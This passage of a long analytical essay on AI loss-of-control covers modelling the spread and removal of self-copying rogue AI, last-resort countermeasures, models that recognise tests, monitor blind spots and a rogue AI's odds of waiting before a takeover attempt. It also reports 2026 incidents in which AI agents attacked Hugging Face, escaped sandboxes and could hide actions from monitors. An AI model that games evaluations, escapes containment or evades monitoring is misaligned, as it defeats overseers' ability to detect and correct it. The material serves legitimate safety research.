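| 1 | 126 | 353 |
| 2 | 79 | 399 |
| 3 | 11 | 464 |
| 4 | 0 | 556 |

The defenders win if fewer than 100 new copies appear each day. At 41 per cent daily growth, the system passes that limit at about 241 copies, shortly after day 9. Delaying the response from day 8 to day 10 therefore turns a four-day clean-up into a failure. In the July incident, OpenAI took 23 days after the June alarm to understand what its agents were doing.

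Growth cannot continue forever, because each copy needs suitable hardware. Suppose the system can reach only enough processors for 300 copies. The defenders can still remove every copy, even if they start after all the processors are full. On the first day the copies have no room to multiply, so removing 100 leaves 200, which is below the break-even number. The last copy is gone on the seventh day. With these growth and removal rates, the defenders can remove every copy however late they start, as long as the ceiling is below about 341 copies.

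If there is room for 1,000 copies, removing 100 a day is useless, because the other 900 can fill the gap by the next day. To eliminate them all, the defenders would need to remove at least 293 a day. At 300 a day they would finish in 11 days, although more than 500 copies would remain after the first week.

This gives people two ways to prepare before anything escapes. They can train more defenders, or they can lower the ceiling, for example by having cloud companies check who rents large numbers of processors. However, the system might raise the ceiling by stealing money to rent more machines, or by making a smaller version of itself that runs on cheaper ones.

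The assumption that defenders can find every copy is probably the most generous. If they missed just one, it could grow back to 160 copies in about 15 days. Defenders would also tend to find the badly hidden copies first, so their progress might slow towards the end. But some early copies might fail by chance, just as most introductions of a superspreading virus die out, and a system that needs expensive hardware may double much more slowly than every two days.

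### Last resorts and their costs

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, considered what the United States could do if a hostile AI had already spread around the world. He assumed that the AI was about to cause a catastrophe and could survive without people to maintain its machines. He looked only at measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice. He found three candidates and thought none was likely to be reliable.

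One option for stopping a loose AI system is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can induce damaging voltages in wires and electronics below. But a single weapon produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimated that the United States would need 50 to 100 explosions to cover its own mainland, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

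Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a metal-clad building without windows cuts it to about a tenth, so the machines in data centres might survive. Vermeer thought nobody could learn the real effect without setting off a pulse. The pulse could also wreck power grids that people depend on, perhaps leaving people weaker and the AI largely intact. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

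Another possibility is to shut down the internet, which might keep the AI from making more copies and coordinating the ones it has. Vermeer examined disrupting the routes between networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the main junctions and cables. Many of the organisations involved are outside the United States. There are more than 1,000 junctions and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

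An AI might not need the directory, which exists mainly because people remember names more easily than numbers. Meanwhile, banks, emergency services and power companies would lose connections they rely on. Even a successful shutdown would leave every existing copy of the AI running, and people would have to organise the search for those copies without the internet.

Vermeer also considered releasing simpler AI tools against the rogue system. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread across computers and use up the processing power the AI needed. Another would look for copies of the AI and delete them. These tools would be more selective than a nuclear explosion, but nobody has built them or shown that they could defeat a sophisticated opponent. They might also escape control. Polio workers faced a similar choice when their main way to stop a spreading vaccine virus was to give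 more live vaccine.

These options are meant for an extreme case, in which a system has already spread worldwide. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or disconnecting part of a network, because they could not stop such a system. Local measures might be enough to stop ten copies in two known buildings, with far less disruption. He concluded that governments should plan together before a crisis and put most of their effort into preventing one.

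Much of that planning is about who decides, and when. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's on-call staff faced this kind of decision on 27 June and let the test continue.

Governments would also need to know whose system it was. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise played senior American officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the source emerged as a key need. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, but it took four more days and a comparison of stolen credentials to establish that the agents were OpenAI's.

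## Do lessons from weaker AI systems hold for stronger ones?

If an AI system could defeat everyone who tried to recall it, people would have to rely on what they had learned from weaker ones. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Barak all expect people to learn something from weaker systems, but they disagree about how much of it will still be true of a system that could take over.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as quoted by a commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, divides AI development into two stages. In the first, AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. This leaves out a system that can resist retraining but can't take over. People would survive its failures and could study them, but they might be unable to correct the system.

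In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky challenged optimists to argue that conditions will change less when AI becomes able to kill everyone than they did when Mars Observer left its test chambers for space. He thought this claim absurd, since engineers understood space far better than anyone understands current AI. But the size of a change doesn't by itself determine whether a lesson still holds.

### Ten dollars and a machine sent to Australia

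Yudkowsky uses the example of lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The comparison holds even if the borrower never gets cleverer, because they only have to be able to judge when stealing is worthwhile.

Suppose a dishonest accountant is sure that his employer would notice any theft, and that he would then lose a career worth $2 million. If trusted with $1,000 and then $100,000, he would take nothing, and neither would an honest accountant. The employer therefore could not tell them apart with these tests, even by repeating them a hundred times. The two would behave differently only when the sum exceeded $2 million.

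The tester's limits can also make a test unreliable. Cold Takes' *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* imagines an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run her company. She could give several candidates temporary control and choose the one whose results pleased her most. But she might hire a sycophant who only did what looked good to a child, or a schemer who planned to behave differently once in the job.

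A commenter on *A non-review* made a more hopeful comparison with a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia even though thousands of things are different there. The commenter accepted that AI will operate under new conditions once its mistakes can kill people, but thought the conditions might be similar in the ways that matter. Pointing out that the conditions differ does not show that failure is likely.

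The answer in this example depends on the machine. A battery-powered drill would work in both countries, but an American hairdryer made for 120 volts would probably burn out on Australia's 230. Manufacturers know that voltage matters and can check it before shipping. AI researchers have no comparable list of which differences matter. One participant in the exchange thought a real chance of taking over was obviously an important difference, because it gives a system a reason to misbehave, but admitted this was little more than intuition.

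The right comparison depends on why a system behaves well. If its goals are acceptable and stay the same as it grows more capable, it is like the drill. If it behaves well because people are watching, it is like the accountant, and watching it for longer will not reveal the problem.

Researchers could test this by convincing a weak system that it could take over and seeing what it did. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page in MIRI's supplement, objects that this works only on a system dumb enough to be fooled. Being told about a weapon also differs from building one and understanding it in detail. These differences are real, but they don't prove that a system that actually could take over would behave differently. The more immediate difficulty is that AI models are learning to recognise tests.

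### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They studied whether training could stop models from acting covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's models to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting, then ran 26 kinds of test, with more than 180 set-ups, chosen to be unlike the training.

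The training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. That is some evidence of transfer, since the model had not practised on those tests. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. A model acted covertly less often when the researchers raised its awareness of being tested, and more often when they lowered it. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

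Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In the other 10 per cent, and in real use, it acts covertly 4 per cent of the time. The measured rate of covert action would then be 0.4 per cent, a tenth of the true figure. A successor that recognised every test would score zero even if it acted covertly just as often in real use.

The researchers knew about the problem only because they could read the models' reasoning. They warned that reading it would become less reliable as the reasoning moved away from ordinary English. If they could not follow a model's reasoning, it would be harder to tell whether the model had behaved well on principle or because it had recognized that it was being tested.

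Another commenter on *A non-review* pointed out that even if a system's reasoning is readable, a monitor could miss one brief thought in which the system decides not to consider a takeover until it can win. Researchers might improve the monitor after every failure they caught, but they couldn't fully test it until a system was able to take over.

### Faults that tests still catch

Tests still find serious faults. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived at high rates, according to the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published in May 2025. Any ability that version had to recognise tests did not prevent Apollo from finding this fault.

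Apollo's advice applied only to the early version, so Anthropic had to make a separate judgment about the later version it released that month. This supports Barak's view that developers can learn at each step, provided they reassess each new version. But it is weaker evidence about a system that has a reason to behave well until it can safely stop doing so.

Researchers can also practise repairs on current models, as Christiano hoped they would. They can measure whether a repair helps, try another if it doesn't, and apply one that does to the next model. But they can only do this for failures that someone has already found.

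A falling failure rate can also mean that the remaining failures are harder to see. A commenter on *A non-review* warned against judging progress by how close that rate is to zero. If a company keeps correcting the faults its tests find, it may end up with a model whose faults those tests don't detect.

Barak sees the task as using lessons from problems 1 to n to solve problem n + 1. He suggested in *A non-review* that AI might first match a top human hacker of 2025, then a leading team, and later a national agency, so researchers could see which safety methods kept working along the way. A critic replied that methods often look good when developers train a system lightly towards a target but fail when they train it harder, because the system finds ways to score well without doing what the developers wanted. Barak accepted that things could get worse with scale, but expected people to notice.

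### The same goal in a more capable system

A system might become dangerous even if its goal never changed. People's preferences are too complicated to write down in full, so an AI that developers score by the outcomes it produces works towards a simplified version of them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed goal of this kind leads to catastrophe if the system is capable enough. To avoid this, developers would have to provide an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

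Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. Marklund and colleagues also imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid's software and is scored partly on the number of power cuts. An incompetent agent would struggle to get its changes accepted, but a much more capable one might prevent power cuts in ways nobody would want, such as by stopping new customers from connecting.

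The goal would be safe only in agents as weak as this one, but engineers who had watched the agent for years might conclude that the goal was safe in general. The result is also hopeful, because limiting the agent's ability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces something valuable. But the proof assumes that the agent knows its environment and pursues a fixed goal as well as possible. Current AI does neither perfectly, and developers can change a goal when they find a loophole, provided they find it while the agent is still weak enough to correct.

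### Learning when a mistake is final

Computer scientists have also tried to establish when learning can be safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent can choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever. The agent can learn which is which only by choosing, and it can't undo the choice.

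Most theories of machine learning avoid this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake or start again. Under some theories, an agent trapped in a permanently bad state still counts as successful, because no action available to it is better than any other. That standard is useless for a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well later.

An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), uses a stricter standard. The agent has to get through every step without a catastrophe, so its chances at each step multiply, as in a series of critical tries. With a risk of one in a thousand at each step, an agent has only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 steps. For a 99 per cent chance, the risk per step has to average about one in a million. Ordinary learning theory requires only that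 mistakes become rare on average, but here the total risk over all the steps has to stay small.

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can also learn it when mistakes could be catastrophic. Given enough time, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor and hardly ever needs to ask.

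This guarantee requires what they call local generalisation. If the agent is in situation x and uses what the mentor taught it in situation y, the extra risk must be no greater than:

L × (the distance between x and y)

L is a fixed number, and the distance measures how different the situations are. In the simplest version, the agent follows the mentor's earlier advice in similar situations and asks the mentor when it has seen nothing similar. For example, an AI doctor could apply advice about one patient to another who was similar enough, but would ask a human doctor about an unfamiliar case.

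The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to agents that also have to do their job well, but learning can be extremely slow. The bound on the agent's total shortfall grows with T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the average shortfall that the bound allows takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension, and about four million times as many with ten. A real agent might learn faster than this worst case, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

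The assumptions are also hard to meet for an AI that could take over. The agent only becomes about as safe as its mentor, and nobody has overseen a superintelligence. The agent must also ask for help when it should, but a system hiding its goals would have reason not to. Local generalisation, the assumption that lessons carry over between similar situations, is close to the point in dispute. A laboratory test and a real chance to take over might look alike on everything researchers measured, even if the lesson from one was useless in the other. Similarly, if the engineer's description of each country leaves out the voltage, two countries can look alike even though the American hairdryer works in only one of them.

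### Safety methods that may fail together

Developers could combine several safety methods so that if one fails, another catches the fault. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show why the benefit depends on whether the methods fail in the same cases. If ten methods each failed 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all ten would fail once in ten billion cases. If they always failed in the same cases, using all ten would be no safer than using one.

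Partial overlap is also dangerous. Suppose three methods each fail 10 per cent of the time, and half of each method's failures come from a condition that defeats all three. They would fail together in about 5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent if their failures were independent.

Dung and Mai judged how well seven methods would handle seven kinds of problems. The table shows their judgments for six of the methods and the three kinds of problems most relevant to stronger systems.

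| Method | Could it fail if AI's abilities jump or far exceed ours? | Could it fail if a system starts hiding its goals early? | Could it fail if good behaviour in training does not carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rate the AI's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another AI rates them, using written rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two AIs debate in front of a human judge | Yes | No | Yes |
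| Researchers find and adjust patterns inside the AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developers build an AI that explains things but has no goals | Possibly | No | No |

In the seventh method, a person breaks hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do, and developers use the results to train a stronger one. This method, like every other except the AI without goals, could fail if good behaviour in training did not carry over. If lessons from training stopped holding, several safeguards might therefore fail at once, as Yudkowsky fears.

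The three methods at the top of the table are cheap and fit current ways of training AI, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with adjustments inside the AI, since each makes up for many of the other's weaknesses, but it is unknown whether the two would work together. An AI without goals would avoid more of the problems but might be much less capable, so companies would be tempted to build something else. All these judgements come from argument, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Experiments could show that some methods share fewer weaknesses than they think.

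### What made first attempts succeed

Space engineers have often had to rely on lessons from conditions that differed from those their spacecraft would face. Roughly half of all missions to Mars have failed. The Soviet Union's first two Mars probes, in 1960, never reached Earth orbit. In November 1964 NASA lost Mariner 3 because its protective cover did not come off. Engineers designed a new cover, and Mariner 4 launched three weeks later and flew past Mars the following July.

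The record of Mars landings is more encouraging. By 2021 NASA had landed successfully on nine of its ten attempts, beginning with Viking 1 in 1976. Several new landing methods worked the first time they were used there. Pathfinder bounced down inside airbags in 1997, and in 2012 a hovering platform lowered the Curiosity rover on cables. The Soviet Union did much worse with its early landers. Mars 2 crashed in 1971, and Mars 3 went silent less than two minutes after landing.

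Engineers could not rehearse Curiosity's whole Mars landing on Earth, where the air is thicker and gravity is stronger, so they tested the parts separately and simulated the rest. The method worked here, although Häfele had doubted that testing parts could show how a whole reactor would behave. The engineers knew how gravity and air resistance differ on Mars, and could calculate how those differences would affect each part.

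The Moon landing, which Carlsmith cites as a success on the first try, had similar advantages because it relied on years of smaller attempts. The first six Ranger probes to the Moon failed before Ranger 7 sent back close pictures in 1964. Surveyor 1 landed gently in 1966, which showed that the surface would support a spacecraft. Three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967, and NASA redesigned the capsule before anyone flew in it.

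One lesson from a simulated landing carried over almost exactly to the real one. Flight controllers cancelled the simulated descent, about two weeks before the real landing, because of a computer alarm, and learned afterwards that they could have continued. They then worked out which alarms were serious. When the computer raised similar alarms during the real landing, the controllers recognised them and let the astronauts continue.

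*A Closer Look at Before and After* accepts that good tools and strong theories sometimes let engineers succeed on the first try, but argues that even an excellent theory can fail outside the conditions in which people tested it. Newton's laws predicted motion very accurately, but would have been wrong for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only early warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Less exotic projects can also go wrong. The Castle Bravo bomb exploded with two and a half times the force its designers expected, an example Nielsen (2026) also uses in *Which Future?*.

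Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability* that good engineers succeed partly by refusing bad projects. His example is a reactor that relies on plain water alone to absorb neutrons. An engineer would reject it before building anything, knowing that water also slows neutrons, which helps the reaction, and that its behaviour changes as it heats up. AI researchers can list ways a superintelligence might fail, but they have no theory for predicting which designs would work.

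The Moon also stayed the same however much the astronauts practised, whereas an AI that learns to recognise tests could make them less useful. Testing alone would therefore probably help AI developers less than the engineering record implies. The record does suggest that developers would need to know which differences matter and be able to test for them.

### Measuring how far lessons carry

Researchers could measure part of this directly. Before a new model is tested, they would use its predecessors to predict which faults it will have and how often each will occur. They would publish the predictions so that nobody could adjust them later, and a separate team would run the tests.

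Researchers can score their predictions by averaging the squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the fault appears and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Suppose researchers give each of ten faults an 80 per cent chance of appearing. If eight appear, the researchers score 0.16. If only four appear, they score 0.40, which is worse than if they had said 50 per cent every time.

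Researchers should also count serious faults that nobody had put on the list. Yudkowsky expects stronger systems to have new kinds of problems, while Barak expects most problems to grow gradually from one model to the next. A share of unlisted faults that stayed low over several generations would support Barak, while a sharp rise, especially after a large gain in ability, would support Yudkowsky. A useful baseline would be to predict that faults will stay at their current rates, which researchers should be able to improve on.

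A second experiment could test the safety methods. One team would use only a weak model to develop a method for detecting hidden goals, and then stop changing the method. Another team would secretly train such goals into some stronger models and leave others alone. If the method caught 95 per cent of the altered models at one level of ability, 90 per cent at the next and 85 per cent at the third, researchers could plan for the decline. A sudden fall to 20 per cent would be much more worrying. Even a good result might overstate how well the method works, because planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

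Researchers could also check whether tests predict behaviour in ordinary use. They would measure how often a model acts covertly in tests and compare that with how often it does so in a sample of its real work, reviewed with customers' permission. If the rate was, for example, 0.4 per cent in tests and 4 per cent in real work, the tests would be underestimating covert behaviour tenfold. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show whether the gap was growing.

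All these experiments would use systems that could not take over, so people would still have to extrapolate to one that could. How far they could trust the extrapolation would depend partly on how much more capable the next system was. Accurate forecasts across five small improvements would be weak evidence that a forecast would hold across a single jump as large as all five together.

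## Would a smaller AI failure come first, and would it be acted on?

Predictions about an AI that could take over would be easier to trust if people had already studied a dangerous failure in a weaker one. Researchers call such a failure a warning shot if it is small enough to survive and clear enough to change what people do. A failure is not a warning shot if the company just patches the fault and carries on as before.

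### Clumsy systems and patient ones

Marks and Barak expect weak systems to misbehave clumsily enough for their developers to notice. Small failures are common. By late October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Developers can learn more from early failures if they gradually change how they use a system. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI whose preferences drift the longer it runs. If its developers slowly extend the running time, they can see faults increase before they reach a dangerous level.

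This works best when faults occur independently. Clymer and colleagues caution that there might be no warning signs if many systems failed together, for example because they had all been waiting for a good opportunity.

An AI system with long-term goals could have a strong reason to wait before trying to take over. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding today and would have a 60 per cent chance next year if it is still running. If its developers are 50 per cent likely to replace it before then, waiting gives it a 30 per cent chance. If they are 95 per cent likely to replace it, waiting gives it only a 3 per cent chance, so it does better to try now.

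Companies replace their models often, which might push a misaligned system to act while it is still unlikely to succeed. It would have less reason to act early if it were willing to leave the attempt to its successors, but Barak doubts that it would be.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not wait, but they seem to have been after clues about how a test was scored, which would have been useless to them once the test was over. Their attack is good evidence that systems with short-term goals fail early, but much weaker evidence about systems whose goals are years away.

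### If one catch stops everything

An AI system's early attempts to cause a catastrophe help only if someone catches one before another succeeds. Clymer and colleagues give a simple way to estimate the odds of that. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the developer catches it with probability c. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the system can try again. Suppose also that once the developer clearly catches an attempt, it withdraws all its AI systems until it has made a new case for their safety and had it approved.

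The first attempt succeeds with probability s. A second happens only if the first failed unnoticed, so it adds (1 − s − c) × s to the chance of disaster. The third adds (1 − s − c)² × s, and so on. The whole series adds up to:

chance of disaster = s/(s + c)

If 1 per cent of attempts succeed and the developer catches 20 per cent, the chance of disaster is 0.01/0.21, or about 5 per cent. Nearly four attempts in five go unnoticed, but they do no harm in this model, so only the ratio of s to c matters. The 5 per cent assumes that the system will make a serious attempt. If there is only a one in ten chance of that, the overall risk is about half a per cent.

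The result depends heavily on the developer keeping its promise to stop. If the developer carries on unchanged after every catch, the chance of disaster over n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n, which is about 10 per cent for ten attempts and 63 per cent for a hundred. A real company might stop after only some catches. If h is the share of catches after which it stops entirely, the formula for an unlimited series of attempts becomes s/(s + hc).

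| Catches that stop everything | Chance of disaster within 100 attempts | Chance if the attempts never end |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 5% |
| One in four | 17% | 17% |
| One in ten | 32% | 33% |
| None | 63% | 100% |

A figure of one in four is plausible. OpenAI misread three signs of trouble before the July alarm that led it to shut down its agents. The agents were not trying to cause a catastrophe, but the case shows that a company can detect a sign of trouble without realizing it should stop.

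A developer could also keep going and still do fairly well if it learned enough from each attempt it caught. If each catch let it halve the chance that later attempts would succeed, the total risk would be about 9 per cent, however many attempts there were.

To estimate s and c, Clymer and colleagues suggest that a red team, playing the attacker, work out the best strategies an AI could use. Developers would then build mock situations in which the AI could try those strategies, and count how often it succeeded and how often they caught it. But repeated attempts are not independent, because a system that fails unnoticed may learn how the safeguards work, so the paper recommends giving it practice attempts before measuring its success. If practice raised s from 1 to 5 per cent, the chance of disaster would rise from 5 to 20 per cent.

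The model also assumes that attempts come one at a time. If fifty copies each tried at once, with an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 39 per cent of the time, and a promise to stop after the first catch would not help. A patient system would also wait for a good opportunity. If it waited until it had a 50 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of being caught, the formula would give a 63 per cent chance of disaster. The low figure of 5 per cent therefore applies mainly to clumsy systems that try early.

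### Could safety work make the first failure worse?

Some philosophers have argued that preventing small failures could be a mistake. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be wrong to give it to her. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

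1. An AI safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. If we make AI safer, we should expect it to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not try to make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues call this conclusion highly implausible and present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They don't object to safety measures such as sterilising a scalpel, which does not lead to a more dangerous scalpel.

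The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Suppose that without safety work, AI is certain to fail early and kill 10,000 people, and that with safety work, any failure would come later and kill a million. Safety work would still reduce expected deaths if it cut the chance of failure below 1 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep the risk low enough as AI grew more powerful, partly because the people who write the rules and build the off switches make mistakes. Near-perfect safety also takes precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. AI could help with safety too, but even if the defences were usually ahead, they might fall behind for a while, and the later this happened, the more harm it would do.

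These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't make failure certain. If the risk on the kth dangerous try fell as 1/k², as in the earlier example, people would have a good chance of surviving for ever. No one knows whether it can fall that fast.

Another reply is to soften the fall, for example by putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures such as developing an antiviral drug, but they worry that such measures could also change the timing of failures. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9, the average date is still year 5, but the average damage is 41 units. They accept that handles fixed to the rock could be worth having, since the climber could use them to avoid or slow a fall.

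Their critics could also consider what happens after the first failure. A larger AI failure might teach people more, just as a broken ankle may teach the climber more than a bruise would. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk makes each climb worse, it makes a whole series of climbs worse too. That answer seems too quick, because someone who has broken an ankle may buy a rope or give up climbing. Cappelen and colleagues call the hope that one serious failure would end the climbing "somewhat naive", but admit that they have no decisive argument against it.

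Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who thinks AI will destroy humanity whatever people do, and who wants to prevent smaller disasters on the way. They reply that AI that seems safe may attract more investment, which could bring the final disaster sooner. They find another possible argument, that the benefits of AI are worth the risk, too speculative to rely on.

Their definition of failure counts only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so it leaves out smaller events that people can still learn from, as they did from the attack on Hugging Face. Monitoring can find near misses like that one and raise c, the chance of a catch, so that people get a warning without a disaster. The argument is stronger against training that removes the visible faults but leaves their cause in place, because people would no longer have the small failures to learn from and might still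 face the large one.

### What AI companies stopped in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of stronger models, and weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change did not speed up or stop any particular project, but it removed the commitment in a close race, when a company would be most tempted to continue.

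After the attack on Hugging Face, companies stopped some work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

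OpenAI's first repairs were not enough. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused again, this time stopping both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

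During this pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their sealed environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed work on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents had found no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

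This is how learning from a failure should work, except that the company itself decided when it had learned enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

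Anthropic later chose a longer delay, though no new incident had prompted it. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January 2027. It would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready by then. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow.

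In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), had urged every leading company to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic did so. But it halted less work than it might seem to, because *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (Diario TI) adds that he presented the company's measures as experiments, which it could end. Anthropic's written promises were a poor guide to what it would do, since it gave up a promise to pause in February and then delayed a model anyway nine months later.

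### What companies and the White House promised

In July a letter from AI company employees called for preparations to "pace the frontier", meaning slowing development of the strongest AI if necessary. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how news of the attack on Hugging Face then made many people more alarmed. But because the letter asked only for preparations, a company could agree with it and keep working at the same speed.

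Amodei's September essay asked for an actual slowdown. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because studying the dangers of AI models then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the models were capable enough to learn a great deal from. He estimated that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in July but more capable could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

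His plan had three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first part and has since begun working with such evaluators. The other two depend on people outside the company.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told them that people tolerate significant failures in AI but not commercial airline crashes.

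On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document that calls for each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that problems get fixed. The accord creates no enforceable federal requirement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a giant loophole in it and asked who would audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her own company sells such assessments and she has an interest in stricter rules for them.

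Trump also signed an executive order that day. It tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and puts no duties on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The law firm thought the voluntary accord might still matter, because such commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a responsible company, even one that did not sign. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

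By the end of November, Amodei (2026) was asking, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would let regulators block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own.

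A few hours after the essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In early December, OpenAI's and Anthropic's ideas were still only proposals. Amodei still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thought that even Anthropic's best practices were "woefully inadequate", and that its race to build superintelligence led other companies to race as well.

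### How long a binding rule takes

People have taken very different lengths of time to turn a warning about a technology into a binding rule.

| | Warning | First voluntary halt | First binding rule | Time from warning to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
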